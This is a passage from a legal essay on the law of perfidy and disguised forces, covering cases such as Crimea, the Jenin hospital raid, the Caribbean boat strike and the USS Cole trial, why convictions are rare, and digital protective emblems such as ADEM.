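The Yugoslavia tribunal cited this Nigerian decision in *Tadić* to support a ban on perfidy in civil wars. The tribunal inferred a lot from a judgment about liability for murder. Ngwu knew Nwaoga well, and the judgment does not suggest that the plain clothes deceived him. None of these three cases produced a conviction for perfidy.

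### Why the rule matters little in civil wars

Additional Protocol II gives captured rebels no prisoner-of-war status. A government may prosecute a rebel for shooting a soldier even if the rebel wore a full uniform, so Article 44(3) gives him no legal incentive to distinguish himself from civilians. The Nigerian judges took their rule about disguise from a textbook passage on wars between states, but they could have convicted Nwaoga of murder without it.

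A government can choose to treat rebels more generously. Jackson notes that the Lieber Code allowed the Union to apply the rules of regular war to rebels without recognising their government. International law does not require this, but civilians and captured fighters in a civil war are still entitled to humane treatment, and customary law forbids rebels to kill by posing as civilians.

### Fighters and civilians who look alike

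Article 44(3) applies directly in Ukraine because both Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol. Ukrainian partisans worked behind Russian lines in occupied Kherson in 2022, the kind of setting the exception was written for. If Russia captures a partisan who claims to be a prisoner of war, Article 45 requires it to presume that he is one until a competent tribunal decides. The protection is for members of an organised force under Ukrainian command, so a resident who passes on the position of a tank would not qualify on that basis alone.

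The evidence that fighters in Gaza wear civilian clothes is strong because much of it comes from Hamas, whose armed wing has published videos of men in jeans, tracksuits and T-shirts firing at Israeli tanks. Hamas chose which videos to release, so they cannot show how common civilian dress is. Many of the gunmen who attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 wore military-style clothing, so Hamas had uniforms for at least part of its force.

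Israel never ratified the Protocol, and lawyers disagree about whether its war with Hamas is international. If Article 44(3) did apply, a man who carried a rocket launcher in plain view to his firing position might meet its minimum requirement. It would be harder to defend someone who walked there apparently unarmed and picked up a hidden weapon, as Israel says fighters often do. He would commit perfidy if soldiers spared him because he looked like a civilian and he used the chance to kill them.

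A fighter in civilian clothes is easy to recognise while he is firing a rocket launcher, but the danger to civilians is greater before and after the attack, when he looks like everyone else in the street. Soldiers then have to judge people by how they move, what they carry and where they are, and can easily be wrong, as they were about the three Israeli hostages in Shejaiya.

Disguised attacks can also make soldiers suspect people they might otherwise trust. Jackson describes a bombing in Taji, Iraq, in July 2011, after which neighbours, including young children, ran to help the injured and a second suicide bomber attacked from among them. He also reports that al-Shabaab in Somalia trained women as suicide bombers so that they could pass as civilians.

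Even so, wearing civilian clothes does not justify attacking someone. Article 50 of the Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. In its 2016 manual, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained such a presumption, and Richard traces that position to the Joint Chiefs' long-standing worry that the presumption would be unworkable in combat. The Pentagon revised the manual in July 2023 and now tells commanders to presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise.

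## When do states disguise their own forces?

States disguise their forces to conceal who sent them or to get close to people they want to capture or kill. In 2014 Russia used soldiers without insignia to seize Crimea. In January 2024 Israeli forces dressed as medics and civilians killed three men in a hospital in Jenin, in the occupied West Bank. In September 2025 the United States used an aircraft painted like a civilian plane to attack a boat in the Caribbean, killing 11 people. The charge of perfidy is strongest for the Jenin raid, though it too is open to serious objections.

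The table applies the elements of Article 37 to each operation. It begins with whether an armed conflict existed, because the ban on perfidy does not apply in peacetime.

| Element | Crimea | Jenin | Caribbean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An armed conflict existed | Yes, on the better view | Yes, but policing rules may have governed the raid | Probably not |
| The disguise invited trust in a legal protection | No | Yes | Possibly |
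| The forces meant to betray that trust | No such trust to betray | Probably | Unproven |
| Death, injury or capture | Yes | Three deaths | 11 deaths |

### Soldiers without insignia in Crimea

At the end of February 2014, armed men in green uniforms seized the Crimean parliament and began to surround Ukrainian bases. They had Russian weapons but wore no flags or badges, and journalists called them "little green men". On 4 March President Vladimir Putin said they were local self-defence forces and that anyone could buy such uniforms in a shop. That month a Finnish military magazine studied photographs of the men and identified helmets, machine guns and camouflage that it said only Russia's armed forces issued. On 17 April Putin acknowledged that Russian servicemen had backed the self-defence forces, and in a documentary the following year he described ordering the operation.

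Russia also claimed that Ukraine's ousted president, Viktor Yanukovych, had invited its troops. According to a post on Lawfare, an American site on national security law, the claim mattered because if the new government in Kyiv was legitimate, Russia was occupying part of Ukraine and the Geneva Conventions applied. *The Combatant Status of the “Little Green Men” and Other Participants* (Reeves and Wallace, 2015) treats Crimea as an occupation, separate from the civil war in eastern Ukraine. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court later classified the takeover as an international armed conflict.

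The missing badges did not make the takeover perfidious. A Ukrainian sentry could see that the man in front of him was an armed soldier, but could not tell which government had sent him. A soldier of unknown nationality is not a protected person, so the sentry was mistaken about a fact rather than about legal protection. Gillich (2021), in *Illegally Evading Attribution?*, also concludes that the use of unmarked troops was a lawful ruse, since neither clear legal provisions nor notable state practice forbids it. Article 44(3), which requires fighters to distinguish themselves from civilians, does not mention nationality.

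Putin's cover story is a harder case because a Ukrainian commander who believed it might have thought he was facing civil unrest, not an invasion. He might then have held his fire, since the rules of policing allow much less force. But that restraint does not come from the law of war, so exploiting it is not perfidy. The people in the story were not protected either, because civilians who take up arms and seize military bases can lawfully be attacked while they do so.

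Ukraine could attack the soldiers as enemy forces, with or without insignia, but any it captured would have had a strong claim to prisoner-of-war status because they belonged to Russia's regular forces and wore uniforms. Some commentators went too far in thinking that the missing insignia left them with no legal protection. The analyst Jonathan Eyal, for example, told openDemocracy, a political website, that they were "either mercenaries, terrorists or simply common criminals" and that Ukraine could shoot them or put them on trial.

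Other disguises in Crimea were less defensible. The Ukrainian Helsinki Human Rights Union's *The Occupation of Crimea* (2019) covers unmarked troops in one chapter and perfidy and enemy uniforms in another. Summarising the findings, Coynash (2020) writes that Russian soldiers or security officers dressed as Ukrainian soldiers to get into military sites or to create a false impression of pro-Russian feeling. The group says in its shorter *Violations of International Humanitarian Law by the Russian Federation* (2020) that several incidents can be classified as "perfidy and/or misuse" of the adversary's uniforms. Misuse is the better label for entering a base in Ukrainian uniform, because this breaks Article 39(2) but exploits only the guards' trust in their comrades.

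The rights group also accuses Russia of using human shields while surrounding and capturing the bases. That charge is more serious than the missing badges. It involves real civilians, and Ukrainian soldiers did not fire because those civilians were protected.

### The raid on Ibn Sina hospital

The raid began at about 5:30 a.m. on 30 January 2024, according to the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights (2024). Security cameras filmed about a dozen people in Muslim headscarves, hospital scrubs and white doctors' coats. One carried a rifle in one arm and a folded wheelchair in the other, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel’s Targeted Killings in West Bank Hospital May Have Been War Crime* (2024). The Palestinian news agency WAFA also reported that they brought a doll in a baby carrier (*Undercover Israeli killings in Jenin hospital may amount to war crime*, 2024).

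The team shot dead Mohammed Jalamneh and two brothers, Basel and Mohammed al-Ghazzawi. Basel was a patient in the rehabilitation ward, partly paralysed by an earlier drone strike. The hospital's medical director said the team had executed the men as they slept.

The Israeli military called them a terrorist cell. It said that Jalamneh belonged to Hamas, had supplied weapons for shooting attacks, had planned a raid inspired by the Hamas assault of 7 October 2023, and was hiding in the hospital while preparing an imminent attack. In the Lieber Institute's *The Ibn Sina Hospital Raid and International Humanitarian Law* (2024), Michael Schmitt, an American professor of the law of war, describes the brothers as members of Islamic Jihad, another armed group. He wrote two days after the raid, when the military had not yet explained how the men died.

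On 9 February five independent UN experts called for an investigation into "apparent extrajudicial killings", according to the AFP report *Israel undercover killings in West Bank hospital may be war crime*. Daily Sabah quotes their statement that killing "a defenceless injured patient" in a hospital is a war crime. The experts also regarded the disguise as apparent perfidy.

"Extrajudicial killing" is a term from human rights law, which governs policing. An occupying power polices the territory it holds, and police may kill only when necessary to protect life. If the killings are judged as policing rather than war, Israel should have arrested the three men unless they posed an immediate threat, and what its forces wore makes little difference.

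Schmitt accepts that human rights law governs ordinary policing in the West Bank, but argues that the law of war governed this raid because it targeted members of a party to an armed conflict. Under the law of war, soldiers may kill members of an armed group even in their sleep, and need not try to capture them first. This argument helps Israel justify the killings, but it also subjects the raid to the ban on perfidy, which does not restrict plain-clothes police making an ordinary arrest. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights and two other Palestinian groups allege both extrajudicial killing and perfidy. The two charges are consistent because both bodies of law can apply in occupied territory, but the groups have to prove each one separately.

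The case for calling this perfidy is that the team wore scrubs and headscarves, which invited people to take them for medics and civilians, whom the law of war protects. Schmitt points out that pretending to be a medic without misusing an emblem is not forbidden in itself, so the case depends on whether the team used the pretence to kill.

Schmitt doubts that the team planned to kill Jalamneh. It kept hold of an unwieldy wheelchair after showing its weapons, which suggests to him that it meant to take Jalamneh away alive. Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, which prohibits capture by perfidy, and Schmitt agrees with the Pentagon that customary law does not prohibit it. An earlier raid makes his reading plausible. In November 2015, undercover Israeli agents, one of them posing as a pregnant woman in a wheelchair, entered a hospital in Hebron, seized a wounded suspect and shot his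 cousin dead.

But a plan to capture Jalamneh would not necessarily clear the team. Under the International Criminal Court's definition, a killing can be treacherous if the attacker used the victim's trust to carry it out, even if the attacker did not yet intend to kill when putting on the disguise.

Schmitt also argues that the team drew its weapons on the way up to the third floor, after which nobody could have mistaken it for medics. Spaight's objection to throwing off an enemy uniform just before the first shot applies here too, since by then the disguise has brought the team within reach of its target. Schmitt thinks the ban could reasonably apply from the moment the team entered the hospital and began its search, so on his view much depends on how soon it drew its weapons.

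It is also unclear whom the disguise deceived. Under the court's definition, the attacker must have invited the trust of the person killed. If the three men were asleep, they never saw the scrubs. The disguise would have deceived the hospital's staff and any gunmen outside who might have raised the alarm. The director's account therefore makes the killings look more like executions but weakens the charge of perfidy.

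The killing of Basel al-Ghazzawi does not raise this problem. Schmitt accepts that al-Ghazzawi may have been hors de combat, but raises the possibility that he lost this protection by helping to plan attacks from the hospital. Without evidence that he did, killing a partly paralysed patient is a more straightforward war crime than perfidy, and would be one even if the team had come in full uniform.

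Israel has used such methods for decades. Its undercover units Duvdevan, part of the army, and Yamas, part of the Border Police, specialise in passing as Palestinians. According to Daily Sabah, the Jenin raid was a joint operation by the army, the Border Police and Shin Bet, the domestic security service. In Balata eleven months later, Israeli soldiers used a vehicle marked as an ambulance. That case is easier to judge, because misusing a medical transport is unlawful even if it deceives nobody.

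### The disguised aircraft in the Caribbean

On 2 September 2025 the United States attacked a speedboat that had left Venezuela with 11 people on board. The Trump administration said the boat was smuggling drugs. Nine people died in the first strike. The other two climbed onto part of the overturned hull and drifted for about 45 minutes, according to *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026). Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, then ordered a second strike that killed them.

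The New York Times revealed the aircraft's appearance on 12 January 2026 in *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane*, by Savage, Schmitt and colleagues. Officials told the reporters that the aircraft had no military markings and carried its munitions inside the fuselage. Its transponder, a radio device that identifies an aircraft, was broadcasting a military tail number. *U.S. plane used in boat strike* (2026), a Washington Post report published in the Philadelphia Inquirer, adds that it was a crewed Air Force plane and that the military had painted it before anyone planned this operation. Nobody has publicly confirmed the aircraft type. Plane-spotters had photographed a white 737 with a blue stripe in the US Virgin Islands in early September, but it may not be the same aircraft.

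The Pentagon replied that it reviews every aircraft for compliance with the law of armed conflict before using it. That review does not rebut the charge, because an aircraft that is lawful to own can still be used unlawfully. Todd Huntley, a former military lawyer for special operations forces, said that such a plane could properly carry weapons for self-defence during a hostage rescue, but objected to its use in an offensive attack. According to CBS News' *U.S. attack on alleged drug boat from Venezuela*, Pentagon officials said that they had used this plane because the operation came together quickly, and that they had not meant to mislead anyone.

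**Was there an armed conflict?** For months before the disclosure, lawyers had disputed the administration's claim to be at war with drug cartels. Fighting between a state and a non-state group counts as a war only if the group is armed and organised and the violence is sufficiently intense. An analysis on Just Security, an American law journal, finds that neither condition was met. It concludes that the strike therefore could not have been perfidy, but that it violated the right to life and may have been murder under national law.

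In Kaur's CNN article *Did the Trump administration commit ‘perfidy’?*, two specialists, Gary Solis and Tess Bridgeman, took the same position. Bridgeman warned that even debating perfidy "legitimizes the idea that there's a war". Dru Brenner-Beck, a retired US Army judge advocate, was less certain because she thought the later American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, might lead a court to treat the strike as part of a war between the two countries. The White House maintained that the strike was "fully consistent with the law of armed conflict".

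Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026) calls the killings extrajudicial executions, but argues that the strike was perfidious even under the administration's theory that the law of war applied. Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force major general and military lawyer, objects in *Perfidious planes?* (2026) that critics who deny there was a war cannot also allege perfidy. They can do so in the alternative, as Human Rights Watch does, because a government that claims a right to kill under the law of war must also accept that law's limits.

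**Did the plane deceive anyone?** The officials said the plane swooped low enough for the people on the boat to see it, and the boat then turned back towards Venezuela. Dunlap treats this as strong evidence against perfidy, since frightened people were not relying on legal protection. He also quotes an earlier New York Times report that they had "spotted a military aircraft stalking them". But according to *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (Turse, 2026), the plane would have looked civilian to them. People can flee from a low-flying plane without knowing whose it is. This was also the campaign's first strike, so even a smuggler who recognised a military plane would probably have expected arrest rather than a missile.

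The transponder signal is ambiguous evidence. A crew determined to pass as civilian would be unlikely to broadcast a military identity to every airport and air force in range. But the people on the boat probably could not receive the signal and could judge the plane only by its appearance. Dunlap replies that drug cartels had begun importing scanners to detect government drones, though nobody has reported that this boat carried one.

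The published evidence does not prove an intent to betray. In Salon's *The US used a disguised plane in the first drug boat strike*, Geoffrey Corn, the former military lawyer who proposed a ban on attempted perfidy, says the critical question is whether there was a credible reason to use an unmarked aircraft other than its civilian appearance. Haste is a credible reason, particularly as the paint was already on the plane. Dunlap and Just Security add that the military did not need a trick, because the boat could neither outrun an aircraft nor shoot one down. This argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because the boat could still try to turn back, as it did, and a harmless-looking plane might have made that less likely.

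Just Security raises another possible defence, that perfidy covers deception meant to kill people but not deception meant to destroy objects. Turse reports that the administration's secret legal opinion treats the drugs as the target, which fits this defence. But the Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had approved killing the passengers as well as sinking the boat. If that is correct, the deaths were part of the plan and the defence fails.

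The disguise may have mattered more to the two survivors. Surveillance video showed them waving and looking up at the sky. They may not have known that a missile had hit their boat, and if they took the plane for a civilian one, they may have been asking for help. Bradley told lawmakers he did not interpret the waving as surrender. But if the law of war applied, it protected the survivors as shipwrecked people who were out of the fight, so killing them was unlawful whether or not the disguise deceived them.

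If there was a war, the aircraft may have broken a different rule. Only military aircraft may carry out attacks in a war between states, and the prevailing view is that they must bear military markings when they do. The rule goes back to a non-binding draft code of 1923 and does not depend on anyone's intentions. It is unsettled whether the rule extends to wars against armed groups. Just Security notes that the Pentagon's manual allows that markings may be superfluous in some circumstances, but that the Air Force pamphlet the manual cites requires them in combat.

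### What has emerged since January 2026

The military switched to recognisable aircraft, including Reaper drones, for later strikes. It has not said whether legal concerns prompted the change. The Washington Post reported that some Pentagon officials had debated the use of the plane after the strike. A former official said there was also concern about exposing a secret capability in an attack on people who posed no threat.

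In June 2026 Turse reported that a senior officer on the Joint Staff had told Congress in a closed briefing that some of the dead may have been victims of human trafficking. This could explain why the boat carried 11 people, when almost every later strike killed one to four people.

No public investigation has decided whether the disguise was lawful. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called for further investigation in January. Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate U.S. military's boat strikes in Latin America* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general will examine whether the strikes followed the military's standard targeting process. The review will not consider whether the strikes were legal, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people*, which reports that the campaign had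 killed at least 240 people by October 2026.

Ben Saul, a UN human rights expert, concluded in September that the attacks "amount to serial extrajudicial killings", according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade*. The article also reports that the strikes paused from late June until August, after which the regional command tightened its rules for identifying boats. The command has kept the details secret.

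### Does undercover work spare bystanders?

Schmitt describes the Jenin raid as an alternative to an attack on the hospital. A small team went in, killed three men and left, and most medical care continued with little interruption. An armed convoy might have had to fight through the streets to reach the same ward, and an air strike could have killed many patients. A hospital spokesperson said the team had attacked doctors and nurses, but Schmitt writes that the video shows only a search of one staff member.

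This is a good reason to prefer an undercover raid to a larger attack, but Israel may have had other options. It could perhaps have waited for Jalamneh to leave, although it said he was about to carry out an attack.

The same defence does not work for the Caribbean strike. There is no evidence that the disguise spared anyone, since the strike killed everyone on the boat. If some of them were trafficking victims, stopping and boarding the boat could have saved them.

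The main objection to such disguises is that they make real civilians and medics look dangerous. Michael Meier, a former US Army specialist in the law of war, told CBS News that an enemy attacked by a civilian-looking plane might then treat civilian aircraft as hostile. In Jenin, gunmen who saw the hospital footage have reason to suspect an unfamiliar nurse or a woman with a baby carrier.

As with misused ambulances, nobody appears to have measured how often such suspicion leads to violence. An army can count the bystanders it avoided killing during an operation much more easily than the medics it put at risk afterwards. Limiting disguises to rescues and arrests would reduce the killing but not remove this danger, because guards who learn that soldiers dressed as nurses will be wary of nurses whatever the purpose of the operation.

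## Why are convictions for perfidy so rare?

No international court appears to have convicted anyone of perfidy, and national courts have done so only a few times. The clearest modern case is Abd al-Hadi al-Iraqi, an al-Qaeda commander who pleaded guilty at Guantánamo Bay in 2022. Prosecutors can usually charge a captured rebel with murder, which is easier to prove, and governments seldom try their own forces for using disguises. Much misuse of protective signs also kills or injures nobody, so it is not an international crime.

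### What the international crimes cover

Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) contain four relevant offences.

| Offence | Acts covered | Type of war | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol I, Article 85(3)(f) | Perfidious use of a protective emblem or another recognised protective sign | International | Death or serious injury |
| Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(vii) | Improper use of a flag of truce, the Geneva emblems, or the flag, insignia or uniform of the enemy or the UN | International | Death or serious injury |
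| Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(xi) | Treacherous killing or wounding of people belonging to the hostile nation or army | International | Death or a wound |
| Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(e)(ix) | Treacherous killing or wounding of a "combatant adversary" | Non-international | Death or a wound |

Under Article 85, perfidy is a grave breach only if it involves a protective sign, as when a soldier kills from behind a white flag. A soldier who pretends to surrender by raising his empty hands and then kills does not commit a grave breach, although he does commit treacherous killing under the Rome Statute.

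Prosecutors must prove intent to betray for treacherous killing or wounding, but not for the improper use of signs under Article 8(2)(b)(vii). For most of the signs, it is enough that the accused should have known that the law prohibited the use.

In a war between states, the victim of treachery can be a civilian of the enemy nation. Case Matrix Network explains that in a civil war, the victim must be fighting for the other side. Most of the people killed by the 2018 Kabul ambulance bomb were civilians, so a prosecutor would have to charge most of those deaths as a different crime.

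### What they leave out

None of the four offences covers **capture**, although Article 37 forbids it.

The offences also leave out **deception that harms nobody**. Soldiers who move ammunition under a red cross break Article 38, but no international court can try them for it unless someone is killed or seriously injured as a result. The Rome Statute does punish attempts to commit any of its crimes, so a gunman who feigns a wound, fires at his rescuer and misses could face trial for attempted treacherous killing, even though Article 37 does not cover attempts.

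**Emblem misuse in civil wars** is the largest gap, because the Rome Statute has no counterpart to Article 8(2)(b)(vii) for those wars. Additional Protocol II forbids the misuse but does not make it an international crime. The ICC could not try the men who painted "UN" on a car at Timbuktu for the disguise itself, but it could try them for treacherous killing or wounding if a prosecutor could link the disguise to a casualty.

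### Emblem laws in peacetime

National laws fill part of this gap. The First Geneva Convention forbids unauthorised use of the red cross in peace as well as war, and requires states to act against it. The usual offenders are businesses, which put the emblem on pharmacies, first-aid kits or toys. In 2017 the British Red Cross objected to the tiny red crosses on ambulances in the video game *Prison Architect*, and the developers changed them.

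These laws don't require an armed conflict or a victim, and their penalties are correspondingly light. British law provides for a fine and forfeiture of the goods. The American maximum is six months in prison. For a grave breach, a British court can impose up to 30 years, or life if the crime involved murder. The American War Crimes Act allows the death penalty if a victim dies.

Ukraine's criminal code has an offence between ordinary misuse of the emblem and war crimes. Ordinary misuse carries a fine or up to six months' detention. Wearing the emblem without authority in a combat zone, or abusing it under martial law, carries up to two years in prison. Violating the laws and customs of war carries eight to twelve years, or up to life if the violation involved murder.

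Colombian law goes further than the Rome Statute. Article 143 of the penal code makes it a crime to pose as a protected person or misuse a protective sign in order to harm or attack an adversary, even if nobody is hurt. The penalty was three to eight years in prison until a 2004 law increased it. The article was in force when a soldier put on a red cross bib for Operation Jaque, but a defence lawyer could have argued that he meant to free hostages, not to harm or attack anyone.

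### The USS Cole case

On 12 October 2000 two men in civilian clothes brought a small boat alongside the American destroyer USS Cole in the port of Aden, Yemen. They waved to the crew, then detonated explosives that killed 17 sailors. American prosecutors accuse Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, a Saudi, of organising the attack for al-Qaeda.

The charge sheet reproduced by Jackson alleges that the bombers led people on board to believe the bombers were entitled to protection under the law of war, and used that belief to kill. The other charges include murder, terrorism, conspiracy and attacking civilians, according to U.S. Army information on the case. Some of these concern a failed attack on another destroyer, USS The Sullivans, in January 2000, and an attack on the tanker Limburg in 2002.

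Perfidy is central to the case because a warship is a lawful target in wartime. Prosecutors rely on it to show that the attack on The Sullivans was attempted murder "in violation of the law of war". But the ban on perfidy applies only in an armed conflict, and al-Nashiri's lawyers have argued that the United States was not yet at war with al-Qaeda in 2000. If they are right, the bombing was not perfidy, though it was still mass murder under ordinary criminal law. The sailors may also have let the boat approach because they took it for a harmless harbour craft, without thinking about the law. On Onishi's view of civilian disguise, however, the court need not decide what they were thinking.

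The case has been slow mainly because of how the United States treated al-Nashiri. It captured him in 2002 and held him in secret CIA prisons, where interrogators waterboarded him. La Nación's *Comienza en EEUU selección de jurado para juicio a acusado de atentado* reports that prosecutors charged him in April 2011 and that a military judge excluded his confession in August 2023 because years of abuse had tainted it. Nessuno tocchi Caino's *Pentagon Official Rejects Plea Deal in U.S.S. Cole Bombing Case* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a Pentagon official rejected a plea agreement with a sentence of up to life. The rejection left al-Nashiri facing a possible death sentence.

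His lawyers then argued that a brain injury caused by torture had left him unable to understand the proceedings. The judge found him competent (Rosenberg, *Trial Judge Finds Defendant in USS Cole Bombing Case Competent*, 2026), and jury selection began on 2 November. The first eight jurors were in place by 19 November (Just Security, *Guantanamo Dispatches*, 2026), and the trial had begun by 2 December (NPR, *Why the case against the accused mastermind of the U.S.S. Cole attack*, 2026). The proceedings should last at least six months (Gulf News, *Lawyer questions Al Qaida suspect's competence before USS Cole bombing trial*), so a verdict is unlikely before May 2027.

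### The conviction of Abd al-Hadi al-Iraqi

Al-Iraqi, who says his real name is Nashwan al-Tamir, commanded al-Qaeda fighters in Afghanistan in the early 2000s. He pleaded guilty on 13 June 2022 (Associated Press, 2022). Court TV's *Iraqi held by US at Guantanamo pleads guilty to war crimes* reports that he admitted four of the five charges against him.

One was treachery, for bombings that killed at least three soldiers, from Canada, Britain and Germany. The judge said that car bombers or suicide bombers posing as civilians had killed them, according to a press report quoted in *End 24 Years Of Injustice*, an article by the campaign group Close Guantánamo. Al-Iraqi was responsible as the bombers' commander. He had a duty to stop the attacks if he knew of the plans, and to punish the attackers if he learned of the attacks only afterwards.

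On 20 June 2024 a military jury sentenced Abd al-Hadi al-Iraqi to 30 years, the longest sentence it could impose. His plea agreement allows the Pentagon official in charge of the commissions to suspend any confinement after 13 June 2032, according to Judicial Watch's *ISN 10026 Abd Al Hadi Al Iraqi, Sentencing Hearing* (2024). In January 2025 the United States was planning to move him to a prison in Iraq, and he sued to stop the transfer.

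The conviction is a limited precedent. Because al-Iraqi pleaded guilty, prosecutors did not have to prove at a contested trial that the bombers had invited trust in their civilian status. The sentence also covered more than treachery. West Hawaii Today (2024) reports that he admitted his insurgents had killed 17 American and allied troops. He also pleaded guilty over an attempt to shoot down a medical helicopter.

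### Other courts

Case Matrix Network says there is no international case law on treacherous killing or wounding, and that still appears to be true. The ICC has convicted about ten people of war crimes or crimes against humanity, for acts such as recruiting child soldiers, murder, rape and destroying shrines, but no one of treachery.

In *Tadić*, the Yugoslavia tribunal included the ban on perfidy among the rules of civil war, but it did not convict anyone of perfidy. It had an obvious opportunity to do so after July 1995, when Bosnian Serb soldiers near Srebrenica used stolen United Nations equipment to persuade Bosnian Muslim men to surrender, and their forces then killed thousands of prisoners. The tribunal convicted senior Serb officers of genocide, murder and other crimes.

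The Second World War produced a few convictions for closely related offences. In 1946 an American court at Dachau convicted a German soldier, Heinz Hagendorf, of firing at American troops from an ambulance displaying the red cross, and sentenced him to six months. Others went to prison for using the Tachibana Maru to carry troops and weapons. Skorzeny was acquitted of treachery.

A later Guantánamo case nearly tested the law. Prosecutors charged Mohammed Jawad, a young Afghan, with attempted murder for allegedly throwing a grenade into a vehicle carrying two American soldiers and their interpreter in Kabul. They did not charge him with perfidy, but they argued that the attack violated the law of war partly because he had pretended to be a civilian. The judge let them try to prove this at trial. The trial never took place, because much of the evidence came from statements obtained through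 threats and abuse, and the United States sent Jawad home in 2009.

Perfidy convictions are harder to count in Colombia and Ukraine. Nobody seems to have published a count of judgments under Colombia's Article 143. Ukraine has convicted many Russians of war crimes, but it tries perfidy under a general article on violations of the laws of war, so a list of convictions under that article does not show which involved perfidy. The killings at Makiivka, which prosecutors classified as Russian perfidy, are unlikely to lead to a conviction because the suspected gunman appears to have died there.

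### Which explanations fit the record?

Some perpetrators die in the attack and cannot be tried, as with the bombers who attacked the Cole and the ambulance driver in Kabul. But suicide attacks have organisers, and al-Iraqi's conviction shows that a court can punish a commander for his men's treachery. The Taliban promised to investigate the Kandahar ambulance attack, but no trial is known to have followed. The deaths of perpetrators also cannot explain the lack of charges after Operation Jaque, the Jenin raid or the Caribbean boat strike, because those who carried them out survived.

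Proving intent is a serious obstacle in cases of alleged false surrender, such as Nasiriyah, but a much smaller one when someone has packed an ambulance with explosives and driven it to a police post. In such cases, it may be harder to prove that the guards relied on the ambulance's legal protection and that this led to their deaths than to prove intent. The lack of international convictions under Article 8(2)(b)(vii), which requires no intent to betray, also suggests that intent is not the main problem. However, that offence applies only in wars between states, and many of the best-documented attacks took place in civil wars.

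One explanation is that states protect their own forces. Colombia brought no reported charge over Operation Jaque, despite Article 143, the leaked video and the president's admission. The ICC had no jurisdiction because Colombia had used an option in the Rome Statute to exclude war crimes until November 2009. The Pentagon's current review of the Caribbean strikes will not consider whether they were legal. Such protection probably best explains the lack of trials over governments' own disguises, although some of those operations may not have been perfidy. It does not explain why governments so rarely charge captured insurgents with perfidy.

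Prosecutors prefer murder charges, and the evidence for this is strongest in cases against rebels and saboteurs. Nigeria convicted Nwaoga of murder, and Singapore did the same with the Indonesian bombers. Jackson describes earlier cases of Soviet and Israeli special forces in civilian clothes and notes that none led to a charge of perfidy. They were accused of espionage, sabotage or unlawful belligerency instead. A rebel has no immunity for killing soldiers, and murder already carries the heaviest sentence, so a prosecutor who can prove the killing gains little by also proving that the victim believed a legal protection applied.

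This reasoning does not apply to regular soldiers in a war between states. Combatant immunity rules out an ordinary murder charge, so a charge based on perfidy may be the only way to punish a killing by deception. But the enemy has to capture the suspect or try him in his absence. Ukraine has captured thousands of Russian soldiers and already tries war crimes in its ordinary courts, so it is one of the most likely places for such a conviction.

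## Can electronic and digital signs be harder to fake than painted ones?

Electronic and digital signs can be harder to fake than painted ones if they carry a cryptographic signature, which an impostor cannot produce without stealing a secret key. The lights and radio signals that the law already provides for have no such signature, so anyone with suitable equipment can send them. The ICRC is developing a signed emblem for computer systems, but in July 2026 it still had several years of testing ahead. Even an unforgeable signature on an ambulance would show only who authorised the vehicle, not who is riding in it.

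### The signals in Annex I

According to ICRC advisers D'Cunha and Vignati, the organization had concluded by the 1970s that a visual emblem alone could no longer protect effectively. Annex I of Additional Protocol I therefore defines distinctive signals that medical units and transports may use alongside the emblem. The 1977 version provided for a flashing blue light for medical aircraft, a radio message and a radar code. A revision adopted in 1993 also recommended the blue light for protected ships and added a sound signal that submarines can detect.

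| Signal | What a receiver learns | What an impostor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Blue light, 60 to 100 flashes a minute | The aircraft or ship claims to be medical | A blue lamp |
| Radio message in English, after an urgency call and the word "medical" | Call sign, position, number and type of transports, route and timing | A radio |
| Radar transponder code | Which notified transport this claims to be, and where it is | A standard transponder and the code |
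| Underwater sound: YYY in Morse, then the ship's call sign | The claimed identity of a nearby ship | An underwater transmitter and the call sign |

None of these signals proves who sent it. The radar mode that the annex gives as an example has only 4,096 possible codes, and the crew sets one on the transponder. The authorities assign a code to each medical transport and notify every party to the conflict, so the code is not secret. The blue light is even weaker evidence on land and at sea, because the annex does not stop other vehicles and ships from using it unless the parties agree to reserve it for medical use. Police cars in many countries also use blue lights.

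The main barrier to faking these signals is legal, because the Protocol applies the rules against misuse of the emblem to them too. A careful receiver can also look for contradictions. If a radio message announces a flight to a hospital in the north but the aircraft turns towards an airbase in the south, the receiver has reason to doubt the message.

All the signals are optional. D'Cunha and Vignati write that some medical ships and aircraft use light and radio signals today, but nobody appears to have published figures on how many do, or on how many submarines listen for the underwater signal.

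### An emblem for computers

The ICRC's digital emblem is meant to mark a hospital's computers for attackers in another country, who can't see the cross on its roof. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) retells an ICRC scenario in which a state releases malicious software that spreads automatically, aimed at the computers that manage its enemy's military supplies. The attackers notice that some machines in its path carry digital emblems and belong to a hospital, so they change the software to spare them. The emblem does not block an attack by someone who ignores it.

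The ICRC began studying digital emblems with research institutions in 2020. After nearly four years of consultations, it settled on a design called ADEM (Authentic Digital Emblem), according to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. An alternative was to put a mark in file names or network addresses, but Liskij and colleagues point out that a dishonest operator could copy a marked file to any machine.

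ADEM relies on digital signatures. Each organisation has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives to everyone. Only the private key can sign a statement, but anyone can use the public key to check the signature, and changing a single character of the statement makes the check fail. Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, sets out the procedure, which works like this for a hospital:

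1. The hospital writes an emblem, a short statement listing the internet names or addresses it covers and the dates on which it starts and expires. It signs the statement with its private key. Linker's specimen emblem lasts about 31 days.
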